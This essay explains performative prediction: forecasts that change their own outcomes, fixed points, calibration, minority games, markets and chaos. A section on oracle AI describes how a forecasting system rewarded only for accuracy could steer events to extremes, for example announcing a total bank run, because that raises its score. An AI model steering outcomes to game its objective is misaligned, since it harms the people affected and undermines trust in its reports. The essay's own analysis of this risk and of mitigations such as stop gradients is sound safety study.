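If the police announce that a riot is likely tonight, some people will stay away and others will come to join in. The announcement is self-defeating if it prevents the riot and self-fulfilling if it causes one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it thinks they may default, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating, because drivers crowd onto a road that an app has forecast to be clear.

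The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible. He argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). But a forecast that changes the outcome need not be wrong, because a forecaster who knows how people will respond can publish the figure that will be right once they have responded.

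### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers made this reply precise in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani called a secret forecast a "private prediction" and a published one a "public prediction".

Take a candidate whose share of the vote depends on the share *p* that a trusted pollster publishes just before the election. Some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate's actual share is

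*V*(*p*) = 0.40 + 0.3*p*

If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 55%. Publishing 55% would produce 56.5%, and publishing 56.5% would produce 56.95%. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the figures settle near 57.1%. A pollster who knows the formula can find that figure directly by solving *p* = 0.40 + 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.40/0.70, and if the pollster publishes it, the candidate gets that share.

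The 1954 papers showed that such a figure exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, so that the response curve has no jumps. Simon's argument uses a square with the published share along the bottom, the actual share up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. The response curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication.

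A forecast that comes true in this way is a fixed point of the response. The same conclusion holds for forecasts of many quantities at once, such as a list of prices, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem states that any continuous rule that sends each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube sends at least one point to itself.

If voters respond abruptly, the graph of results against forecasts has a jump, and there may be no correct forecast to publish. For example, a candidate's supporters might stay at home once they think the election is won, so that the candidate gets 55% of the vote if the forecast is below 50% and 45% otherwise. Every published forecast would then be wrong, even if the pollster knew exactly how everyone would behave.

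### How often people respond smoothly

Critics of the 1954 results have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's view that this assumption conflicts with what we know about societies, and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Grunberg, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), maintained that in most cases where publishing a prediction would normally make it false, at least one correct prediction exists.

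Part of this dispute is about harmless jumps. Votes come in whole numbers, so no real response curve is perfectly continuous. But in an electorate of a million, one vote is 0.0001 of a percentage point, and a forecast that is right to within a few votes is good enough. Large jumps are the problem, and institutions often create them by acting on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. In Wisconsin, students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

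The theorem can also fail for economies that look well behaved. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of traders facing uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. In *Mechanisms and Behavior Prediction*, Kuniavsky (2012) describes two shops that must charge more than a certain minimum price, and proves that they have no equilibrium, so no method known to both shops can always predict what they will do. The example requires that prices can be any fraction of a cent. If the shops must charge whole cents, they have a finite number of prices to choose from, so at least one equilibrium exists, though it may require them to choose prices at random.

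### Finding the right figure

Even when a correct forecast exists, the theorem doesn't help the forecaster find it. The pollster needed the formula for *V*, which no real pollster has. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which voters moved towards parties that were gaining in the polls, while sympathy for losing parties had no detectable effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report disagreement about how strong either effect is.

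A small mistake about how voters respond to a forecast can make it wrong by several percentage points. If voters trust the pollster a little less than expected, and the true formula is 0.40 + 0.2*p*, then publishing 57.1% produces a vote of 51.4%. The correct forecast would have been 50%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, therefore objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making a correct private prediction. That seems too optimistic, because forecasters must also predict the response, and they usually have little data about it.

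When a forecast is a single number, a forecaster who knows the response curve can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The search can be very hard when the forecast contains many numbers. Velupillai quotes a warning that the usual method of approximating a fixed point does not guarantee an answer close to a true one. Wong and Richter (1999), in *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium*, constructed an economy in which a computer can calculate every component but no program can calculate the prices that balance supply and demand.

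There may also be several correct forecasts. Consider a bank whose depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to, and let the share who withdraw be 3*p*² − 2*p*³ when the published forecast is *p*:

| Published forecast | Depositors who withdraw |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all come true. A forecaster who starts at 40% and keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast will drift down to 0%, and one who starts at 60% will drift up to 100%. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose among the three forecasts that come true, but the bank survives only if the forecaster publishes the right one.

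Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". People who join a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them are hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how many people believe it. If they are all trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible. The forecaster needs credibility but little foresight in this case, because people do what the prediction tells them to expect.

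### Updating a forecast until it holds

Machine-learning researchers now study these problems as "performative prediction", a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In their setting, a model makes predictions about many people, such as loan applicants, who respond to it. Their response changes the data, so the owner retrains the model on the new data, people respond to the new model, and so on.

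A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error after people responded to that model. Stability is the property Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon were looking for, extended to models that may never fit the data perfectly.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

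ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the loss, or penalty for errors, rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. For a forecast of one number with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. The first candidate's voters have an ε of 0.3, so each round of correction left 30% of the previous error.

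When ε is larger, retraining can increase the error. If the response near 50% is 1.20 − 1.4*p*, a forecast of 50% comes true. But a pollster who publishes 51% gets 48.6%, and publishing 48.6% gives about 52%, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. The condition can't be loosened, because Perdomo and colleagues found that if any one of their assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

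A better method than retraining could still find the stable model, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model becomes extremely hard in the worst case once people's reactions are slightly too strong for retraining to work. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. They also proved that any method that learns about the response by retraining models may need exponentially many rounds. If each additional quantity doubled the number of rounds, a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more quantities. In a real society, each round also requires publishing a model and waiting for people to respond, and a faster computer would not shorten that wait.

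Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They consider learning methods whose average error ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight, a property many common methods have. If the forecaster keeps all the models that such a method produces and picks one at random each time, the mixture is stable however people respond, even where no single forecast can be right. For the candidate with complacent supporters, a pollster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50%. The result would be 55% half the time and 45% the other half, and no single figure would have fitted those results noticeably better than the pollster's forecasts did. But every forecast would still be about five points off.

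Stability is therefore a weak guarantee of accuracy. A stable forecast may also not be the optimal one, as a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose a school tells a student that they have a probability *p* of passing an exam, and the encouragement raises their true probability to 0.60 + 0.2*p*. The honest forecast is 75%, because announcing it makes the true probability 75%. The school's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), averaged over students, so lower is better. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1875, but a forecast of 83.3% scores 0.1833, even though only 76.7% of the students pass. The school scores better by exaggerating because the extra encouragement makes passing more certain and therefore easier to forecast.

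A forecaster can score well in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the world as it is, while steering means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. Under suitable conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when people react only weakly to forecasts, so a forecaster gains little from steering. A large online platform, whose recommendations affect what millions of people watch, may gain much more.

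### Calibration against an adversary

Forecasters that state probabilities have another way to cope with hostile reactions. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about what it is forecasting, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes to make it fail.

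The forecaster has to use chance, because any fixed rule is open to a diagonal argument in which an adversary who controls the weather sends rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. If the forecaster makes its final choice at random, the adversary may know the method and all past results but has to choose the weather before seeing that day's forecast.

One simple method keeps a record for each possible forecast. A forecast of 0% can only err by having too much rain, and a forecast of 100% only by having too little. So somewhere in between, there must be either a forecast with a perfect record or two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors, much as the pencil had to cross the diagonal. Say that there have been five more rainy days than expected when the forecast was 40%, and five fewer than expected when it was 41%. The forecaster tosses a coin between the two:

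| Weather today | Error at 40%, if chosen | Error at 41%, if chosen | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | rises from 5 to 5.6 | falls from 5 to 4.41 | +0.005 |
| No rain | falls from 5 to 4.6 | rises from 5 to 5.41 | +0.005 |

The expected damage is very small and is the same whatever the adversary does. Over *T* days, methods like this can keep the total error to around *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so making a thousand times as many forecasts cuts the average error to about a tenth. Researchers didn't improve on this rate until 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit improvement, lowering the exponent to about 0.663. This is a mathematical advance but hardly matters to a working forecaster.

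The result doesn't apply directly to published forecasts, because the public sees the number before it acts. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) notes that calibration is impossible in general if the adversary also sees the forecaster's random choice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass a large set of calibration tests, as long as the tests treat nearly identical forecasts alike. This holds however people respond to the forecasts, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the response. Suppose a forecaster picks 49.9% or 50% at random with equal chance, and it always rains after the first and never after the second. The two forecasts are calibrated when grouped together, because it rains about half the time,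 but each is off by about 50 percentage points when checked separately.

### Why calibration isn't enough

A forecaster can also be calibrated but useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The paper splits the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast.

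| Forecast for rainy days | Forecast for dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is badly calibrated but can tell the two kinds of day apart, which is much more valuable than the perfect calibration of the forecaster who always says 50%. Foster and Hart show that calibration errors are easy to correct by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave it. No similar correction can help the forecaster who always says 50%, because that forecast is the same for both kinds of day. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) likewise warns that calibration alone can't distinguish real expertise from an uninformative procedure.

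When forecasts affect events, a calibrated forecaster can get the worst possible score. Perdomo describes an event whose true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the published forecast, or one point above it if the forecast is exactly 50%, so no single forecast matches the true probability. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more passes the calibration tests but has a Brier score of about 0.25. Publishing either 0% or 100% would have scored 0.01, because people would have made the event almost impossible or almost certain.

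### Oracles that choose among futures

Those two extreme forecasts score equally well, though they lead to opposite results. Writers on AI safety worry about this in connection with oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that only answers questions. An oracle seems safer than a system that acts in the world, but its answers affect what people do. If its developers reward it only for accuracy, an oracle forecasting withdrawals from the bank described above can get a perfect score by announcing either that nobody will withdraw or that everybody will. It could announce the second without aiming to harm the bank.

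In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study an oracle that tries to get the best possible score while its predictions influence the world. They use a strictly proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities when forecasts don't affect events. The Brier score is one such rule, but as the school example showed, it can reward exaggeration when forecasts do affect events. One proof in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses the extreme case in which any probability the oracle announces comes true. Every announcement would then be honest, but the expected Brier score would be *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, at 0% and 100%. An oracle optimizing its score would always push events to one of those extremes.

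The stop gradient in Treutlein and Hudson's title changes how the oracle learns. Training normally adjusts a model in whichever direction would improve its score. A stop gradient leaves out any improvement that comes from changing the outcome, so training rewards only moving the forecast towards what happened. In the school example, training would then settle at the honest 75% instead of 83.3%. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but when several forecasts are honest, the starting point determines which one training reaches. In the bank example, training would end at 0% if the forecast started below 50%, and at 100% if it started above.

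Developers could instead score the oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads, so steering wouldn't improve its score. But it would learn to predict what happens when people haven't seen its forecast, and might be wrong once they have, which is why psychohistory had to stay secret. The oracle could also describe how people would respond to each possible forecast, including which forecasts would come true, and let people choose which of those to publish. That seems the best of the three options for a bank run, where almost everyone would choose the same forecast. In an election, whoever chose the forecast would be choosing the winner, and the losing side would have good reason to object.

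More computing power could help a forecaster estimate how people will respond to a forecast and search for one that stays correct after it is published. It could also make the response stronger or more abrupt, if trading programs read forecasts as soon as they appear and act on fixed cutoffs. But a forecast's effect on its own outcome is a separate obstacle from the one in the complexity argument. Morgenstern described it before electronic computers existed. In the example of the complacent supporters, even a pollster with unlimited computing power would fail, because any number the pollster published would turn out wrong.

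## Forecasters who try to outguess one another

A forecaster who keeps a forecast secret can still reveal it by acting on it. If a shop expects a rival to cut prices on Monday and cuts its own on Sunday, the rival can see what the shop expected and may change its plans. A ship can avoid a storm more easily than a pirate, because the storm doesn't change course when the ship turns, while the pirate would, and would also try to predict the turn.

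### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern, who thought that published economic forecasts would defeat themselves, also argued that perfect foresight is self-contradictory. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) retells his example. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, and his enemy Moriarty is pursuing him. Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way. But if Moriarty foresees this, he will go to the earlier station, and Holmes should stay on the train. If Moriarty foresees that too, he will go to Dover, and Holmes should get off early after all, and so on, however many steps ahead they think.

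The example reappeared in the game theory that Morgenstern later developed with the mathematician John von Neumann. In that theory, the solution is for both men to choose at random. Let *m* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Holmes escapes if they choose different stations, so his chance of escape is 1 − *m* if he goes to Dover and *m* if he gets off early. If *m* is more than 1/2, Holmes should always get off early, but then Moriarty should always go to the earlier station. If *m* is less than 1/2, Holmes should always go to Dover, but then Moriarty should always follow him there. Holmes's two choices are equally good only when *m* is exactly 1/2. By the same reasoning, Holmes should give each station an even chance, and he then escapes half the time whatever Moriarty does.

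Game theorists call this game matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If a player chooses at random, nobody can predict the choices more than half the time, however much computing power they have. More power helps only against a player who has habits. Aaronson's simple program could predict people's key presses about 70% of the time because people are bad at being random, but its accuracy would have fallen to 50% if they had used a random-number generator to choose the keys. Rivals can therefore use computers to become harder to predict, but at most as hard as a coin toss.

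The right odds depend on how much Moriarty values catching Holmes at each station. Suppose that catching him at Dover is worth twice as much as catching him at the earlier station. If Holmes tossed a fair coin, Moriarty would always choose Dover. Holmes should therefore go to Dover only one time in three. Moriarty can then expect 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from Dover and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from the earlier station, so he has no reason to prefer either. But Holmes can work out these odds only if he knows how much Moriarty values each catch.

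### Rational players who never learn

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved that rational players who don't know what their opponents want may never learn to predict what those opponents will do. They illustrate the problem with two people, A and B, who play matching pennies every day for snacks. A gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, B gets a Coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

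A only has to predict the approximate probability that B intends to give to heads, not which side B will show. Suppose A thinks B will probably show tails. A will then show tails for certain, to match. If B predicts this, she will show heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random.

But a strictly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B gives A a 12.7% chance of showing heads, B will choose at random only if her tastes in snacks make her two options equally good at exactly that figure. The days played so far could have led her to only a finite number of predictions, while her tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact match is zero. At least one player therefore makes a bad prediction every day.

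This simple version covers players who care only about today's snack. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- The two players' interests are almost exactly opposed, and every equilibrium of the basic game requires them to randomise over all their options.
- Small random amounts, fixed once at the start, alter the players' payoffs, and each player sees only their own.
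- Both players are perfectly rational and give future payoffs less weight than present ones.
- They learn about each other only from past actions.

For almost all payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player's average prediction error never shrinks to zero. The theorem holds for any learning method and any amount of computing power. The published paper says that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which could be small.

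A forecaster can escape the theorem if its conditions don't hold. If A and B played for dollars and cared only about money, each could work out the other's odds. A could also read B's diary. Or B could toss a coin whenever her options were nearly equal, which would barely reduce her payoff but isn't perfectly rational.

Suppose each player in a game like matching pennies assumes that the other will show heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply. Over the long run, the frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium odds. A spectator could therefore forecast the share of heads over a year, even if the players kept mispredicting what the other would show the next day.

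### A bar with room for sixty

With many players, predicting the crowd matters more than predicting any one of them. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people come. They can't consult one another, and they know only the attendance in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because all 100 will go if they expect a quiet night and nobody will go if they expect a crowd.

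Arthur simulated this on a computer. He gave each person a handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the same as five weeks ago". Everyone acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed home those weeks. Average attendance always settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people, and 60% predicted fewer. Individuals kept switching rules for as long as the simulation ran.

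Arthur's bar model has no randomness once it starts, so an outsider who knew everyone's rules could calculate the attendance for every future week. The customers can't, because they don't know one another's rules. But even an outsider who knew none of the rules could have forecast an average attendance of 60. Arthur thought that cleverer rules would not change the results much, but did not test this.

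### The minority game

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the bar problem into the minority game. An odd number of players, *N*, each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Everyone remembers which side won in the last *m* rounds, so there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history. Each player receives at least two random strategies and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

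Moro, in *The Minority Game*, explains that the results depend mainly on the ratio of possible histories to players:

α = 2<sup>*m*</sup> / *N*

If α is above about 0.34, some histories are more often followed by a win for one side than for the other, so a player could profit from the pattern. If α is below that, the patterns are gone, and each history is followed equally often by a win for either side. The number of players needed to remove the patterns roughly doubles with each extra round of memory:

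| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Players needed to remove the patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | about 24 |
| 5 | 32 | about 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 3,000 |

Suppose the left side usually wins after a particular history. Strategies that choose left after that history do well, so more players use them, and the left side becomes too crowded to keep winning. Every pattern disappears this way if there are enough players; otherwise some remain because too few players have strategies that exploit them.

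Removing the patterns doesn't make the players successful. When there are many players for each possible history, large groups use similar strategies and move together, so the losing side is often much bigger than it needs to be. *The minority game* (2007), which examines the model from an economist's point of view, points out that players in this unpredictable phase do worse than they would by choosing at random.

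The patterns disappear only for players with the same memory as everyone else. Moro notes that the sequence of results is still not random, so a player who remembered more might find patterns in it. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (2007) found that the unpredictable phase persists even if only some of the players learn in the best way, but called the effect of a single better-informed player largely unexplored.

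The game is also a better model of crowding than of forecasting. Moro describes simulations by Andrea Cavagna in which the players received random histories instead of the real ones, and the typical size of the losing side stayed the same. The players coordinated by reacting to a shared signal, whether or not it was true.

### Using up the patterns in markets

Financial traders face a similar problem. A trader who expects a price to rise tomorrow buys today, which pushes the price up early. *From Minority Games to real markets* describes how a market with few traders has many profitable patterns, which attract more traders until the patterns are gone.

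Currency trading is a simple example. Changing dollars into yen and then yen into euros sometimes yields more euros than changing the dollars directly. In 1992, HSBC employed a trader full-time to find and exploit such differences, according to *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026). Very fast computers still find them sometimes, but the paper argues that any more powerful trading program also becomes less profitable as more traders use it.

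Published research about the stock market has had a similar effect. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) cites McLean and Pontiff's finding that patterns in share returns lose about half their profit after researchers publish them. It also cites Chen and Velikov's finding that, after trading costs, the average pattern's expected profit is about zero once it has been published. Traders copying the research may explain only part of the decline, because some of the published patterns were probably partly luck.

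*AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that over five years, widely used trading signals lost nearly all their power to predict the returns of shares in China's CSI 500 index. Signals from the AI system it introduces kept working, which fits the idea that signals weaken when many traders use them, though the comparison also promotes the system. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) found that strategies built on large forecasting models became steadily less profitable between early 2023 and early 2025. But the decline didn't speed up when Google's TimesFM models came out, so it is unclear how much of it was due to other traders adopting the same methods.

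Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, may be going through the same process faster. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The founder said the AI could not multiply its money as much again in the next seven months. The AI had already taken the easy money, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left.

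This is an anecdote from someone with a product to promote, and people whose AIs lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences. But more systematic evidence also suggests that easy profits on prediction markets are scarce. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched 3,042 basketball markets on Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, for prices within a single market that guaranteed a profit. It found only seven cases during play, and they typically lasted 3.6 seconds. It also found 290 mismatches between related markets, mostly in the last minutes of games when the score changed suddenly.

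*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated how much an investor would have made by using the forecasts of various election models to trade against Kalshi's prices. No model would have made a profit on the presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million. The only clearly profitable model made its gains on races for individual House districts, whose contracts were six days old and had attracted less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets. Competition probably removes patterns fastest where the most money can be made, and leaves those that would earn too little to be worth finding.

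### Does better forecasting create disorder?

In *Unpredictability in self-recursive systems*, a post to a mailing-list discussion of psychohistory, Chen (2001) conjectured that when people forecast without coordinating, "the amount of system chaos increases with the accuracy of the prediction system" they use, and that this disorder cancels any long-term benefit of better forecasting. Chen calls this a theorem but gives only examples, no proof. In one, countries learn to control the weather and pull it in different directions until no model can predict it. That example is about control, since countries that only forecast the weather would not disturb it.

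Markets give good support to the claim about benefits, because the profit from a better method usually shrinks as others adopt it. The evidence for the claim about disorder is much weaker. In Arthur's bar, competing forecasters removed the cycles but kept average attendance steady. The minority game contradicts the claim more directly if we treat a longer memory as better forecasting. With 301 players who remember two rounds, α is about 0.01, and attendance swings far more than if everyone tossed coins. If they remember seven rounds, α is about 0.43, and attendance swings less than with coins. If they remember 15, the swings grow again, but only to about the level of coin tosses.

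Experiments with language models give the conjecture some support. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had AI agents compete for a limited resource. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents that toss coins. But the groups differed in the personalities the researchers gave the agents and in how randomly they acted, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

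Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, mixed a stronger and a weaker model in a minority game with 11 players, who gained a point for winning and lost one for losing:

| Players using the stronger model | Its average lead per round | Size of swings (coin tossing = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
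| 11 | – | 2.59 |

A single player with the stronger model had a slight advantage, but six such players did worse than those with the weaker model. This may have little to do with forecasting, because any six of the 11 players who make the same choice are in the majority and lose. Chong and colleagues also gave every player a private random number, which could have helped them choose differently, but few choices followed it and the advantage did not return. The experiment used one pair of models and at most three runs of each mixture, so its results are only suggestive.

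Both experiments suggest that similarity is more dangerous than accuracy. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models and found that more capable ones made more similar trading decisions, even after allowing for their shared response to a gap between a share's price and its true value. They then replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market. When the models had sound information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. When the models all read the same false commentary, which said the asset value they had been shown was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Similar forecasters can therefore make a market more or less orderly depending on whether they are right, which is nearly the opposite of Chen's conjecture.

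### What competition makes more regular

Traders who exploit patterns in price changes remove those patterns but create other regularities. If a dollar buys 150 yen or 0.90 euros, competition keeps the price of a euro very close to 150/0.90, or about 167 yen. A forecaster who knows any two of these exchange rates can calculate the third, even if nobody can predict which way any of them will move tomorrow.

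A prediction market can also become more useful as it becomes harder to beat. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 50 cents, and several traders find good evidence that the candidate's chance is 60%. They buy until the price is about 60 cents. Traders can then no longer profit from that evidence, and the next price change is harder to predict, but the price gives everyone a better forecast of the election.

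In the minority game, most individual players also settle on one of their strategies and use it forever when α is close to the point where the patterns disappear. Someone who knew those strategies could predict what most players would do after any history, even though each player is still trying to avoid the crowd.

### Choosing to be predictable

People can also make themselves predictable on purpose. If El Farol sells 59 tickets in advance and admits nobody without one, its customers no longer have to guess whether it will be crowded. They don't need to work out how the others make their forecasts, and faster computers wouldn't bring the uncertainty back.

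Contracts work by changing what people want to do. Suppose a mill promises to deliver flour on Friday or pay the bakery £1,000. If delivery costs the mill £300, the bakery can expect the flour without knowing anything about the mill's software. Game theorists call delivery a dominant action here because it is the mill's best choice whatever anyone else does. Foster and Young extended their theorem to larger groups by adding players who each had a dominant action, so the added players were easy to predict even though the original two were not.

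Commitments like these weaken the complexity argument, because a forecaster can predict the result of a great deal of computing from a few published rules and penalties. Computers may also make commitments easier to make. A firm could publish the program that sets its prices and promise not to change it for a year. Anyone could then run the program to see how the firm's prices would respond to a shortage.

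But people commit themselves only when they gain from being predictable. The mill gains when the bakery can rely on its deliveries. If a fund promised to buy a million shares every Monday, other traders would buy them on Friday and raise the price. Holmes would be foolish to tell Moriarty which station he will get off at, and a binding promise to get off there would make things worse. More computing power could therefore make the cooperative parts of a society, such as deliveries and timetables, easier to forecast, while traders, criminals and generals use it to hide their next moves.

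## What computing cannot supply: exact measurements and missing data

When a general hides an army's next move, enemy forecasters lack a fact they need, and a faster computer can't supply it. Forecasters also lack many facts that nobody is hiding, because no one has measured them accurately enough, or at all. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the exact position of everything, but real forecasters have to start from thermometer readings, surveys and tax records.

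### How fast small errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially, which means that it keeps doubling at regular intervals. Let δ be the initial error, Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is about δ*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the time *T* for which the forecast stays useful:

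*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive this formula in *Predictability*, a review of the physics of chaotic systems, and call λ the Lyapunov exponent. *T* is the forecast horizon if Δ is the typical error of a simple baseline.

Suppose that a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, that errors double every two days, and that the forecast is useful until it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, or ten days. Better thermometers help less than one might hope:

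| Initial error | Improvement in measurement | Useful forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 degrees | – | 10 days |
| 0.0125 degrees | 8 times | 16 days |
| 0.0016 degrees | 64 times | 22 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | about 1,000,000 times | 50 days |

Each eightfold improvement adds only six days. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula, because the formula assumes that the forecaster has the right equations and can solve them instantly.

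The growth rate matters much more than the initial error. If errors doubled every day instead of every two days, the ten-day forecast would last only five days, and the forecaster would have to measure 32 times as accurately to extend it back to ten. If people use faster computers to trade, advertise and change prices more quickly, small errors about a society may also grow more quickly. Chaos could then support the complexity argument even if the forecaster's workload stayed the same. But it is hard to say what the growth rate λ is for a society, or whether a single number could describe it.

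Boffetta and colleagues also assume an outside observer, so the formula leaves out the problem of self-prediction.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is probably the best example of computing power extending how far ahead people can predict. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, estimate the state of each box from observations, and calculate how the air will move from one moment to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a record of its forecast horizon going back to 1981. The horizon is the number of days ahead at which the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal pressure patterns falls below 80% (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*).

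Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts had gained about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, guess that the gain was steady because computing power grew exponentially while the problem got exponentially harder. This fits the horizon formula, in which each extra day requires cutting the initial error by the same proportion again. Satellites and better methods also contributed by giving forecasters a more accurate starting state.

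A more accurate starting state helps short-range forecasts most. In November 2024, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based forecasting system and, among many other changes, began using temperatures from weather stations. Haiden and colleagues report that the system's scores for northern-hemisphere winter temperatures improved by 11% for forecasts one day ahead, but by only 2% for forecasts ten days ahead.

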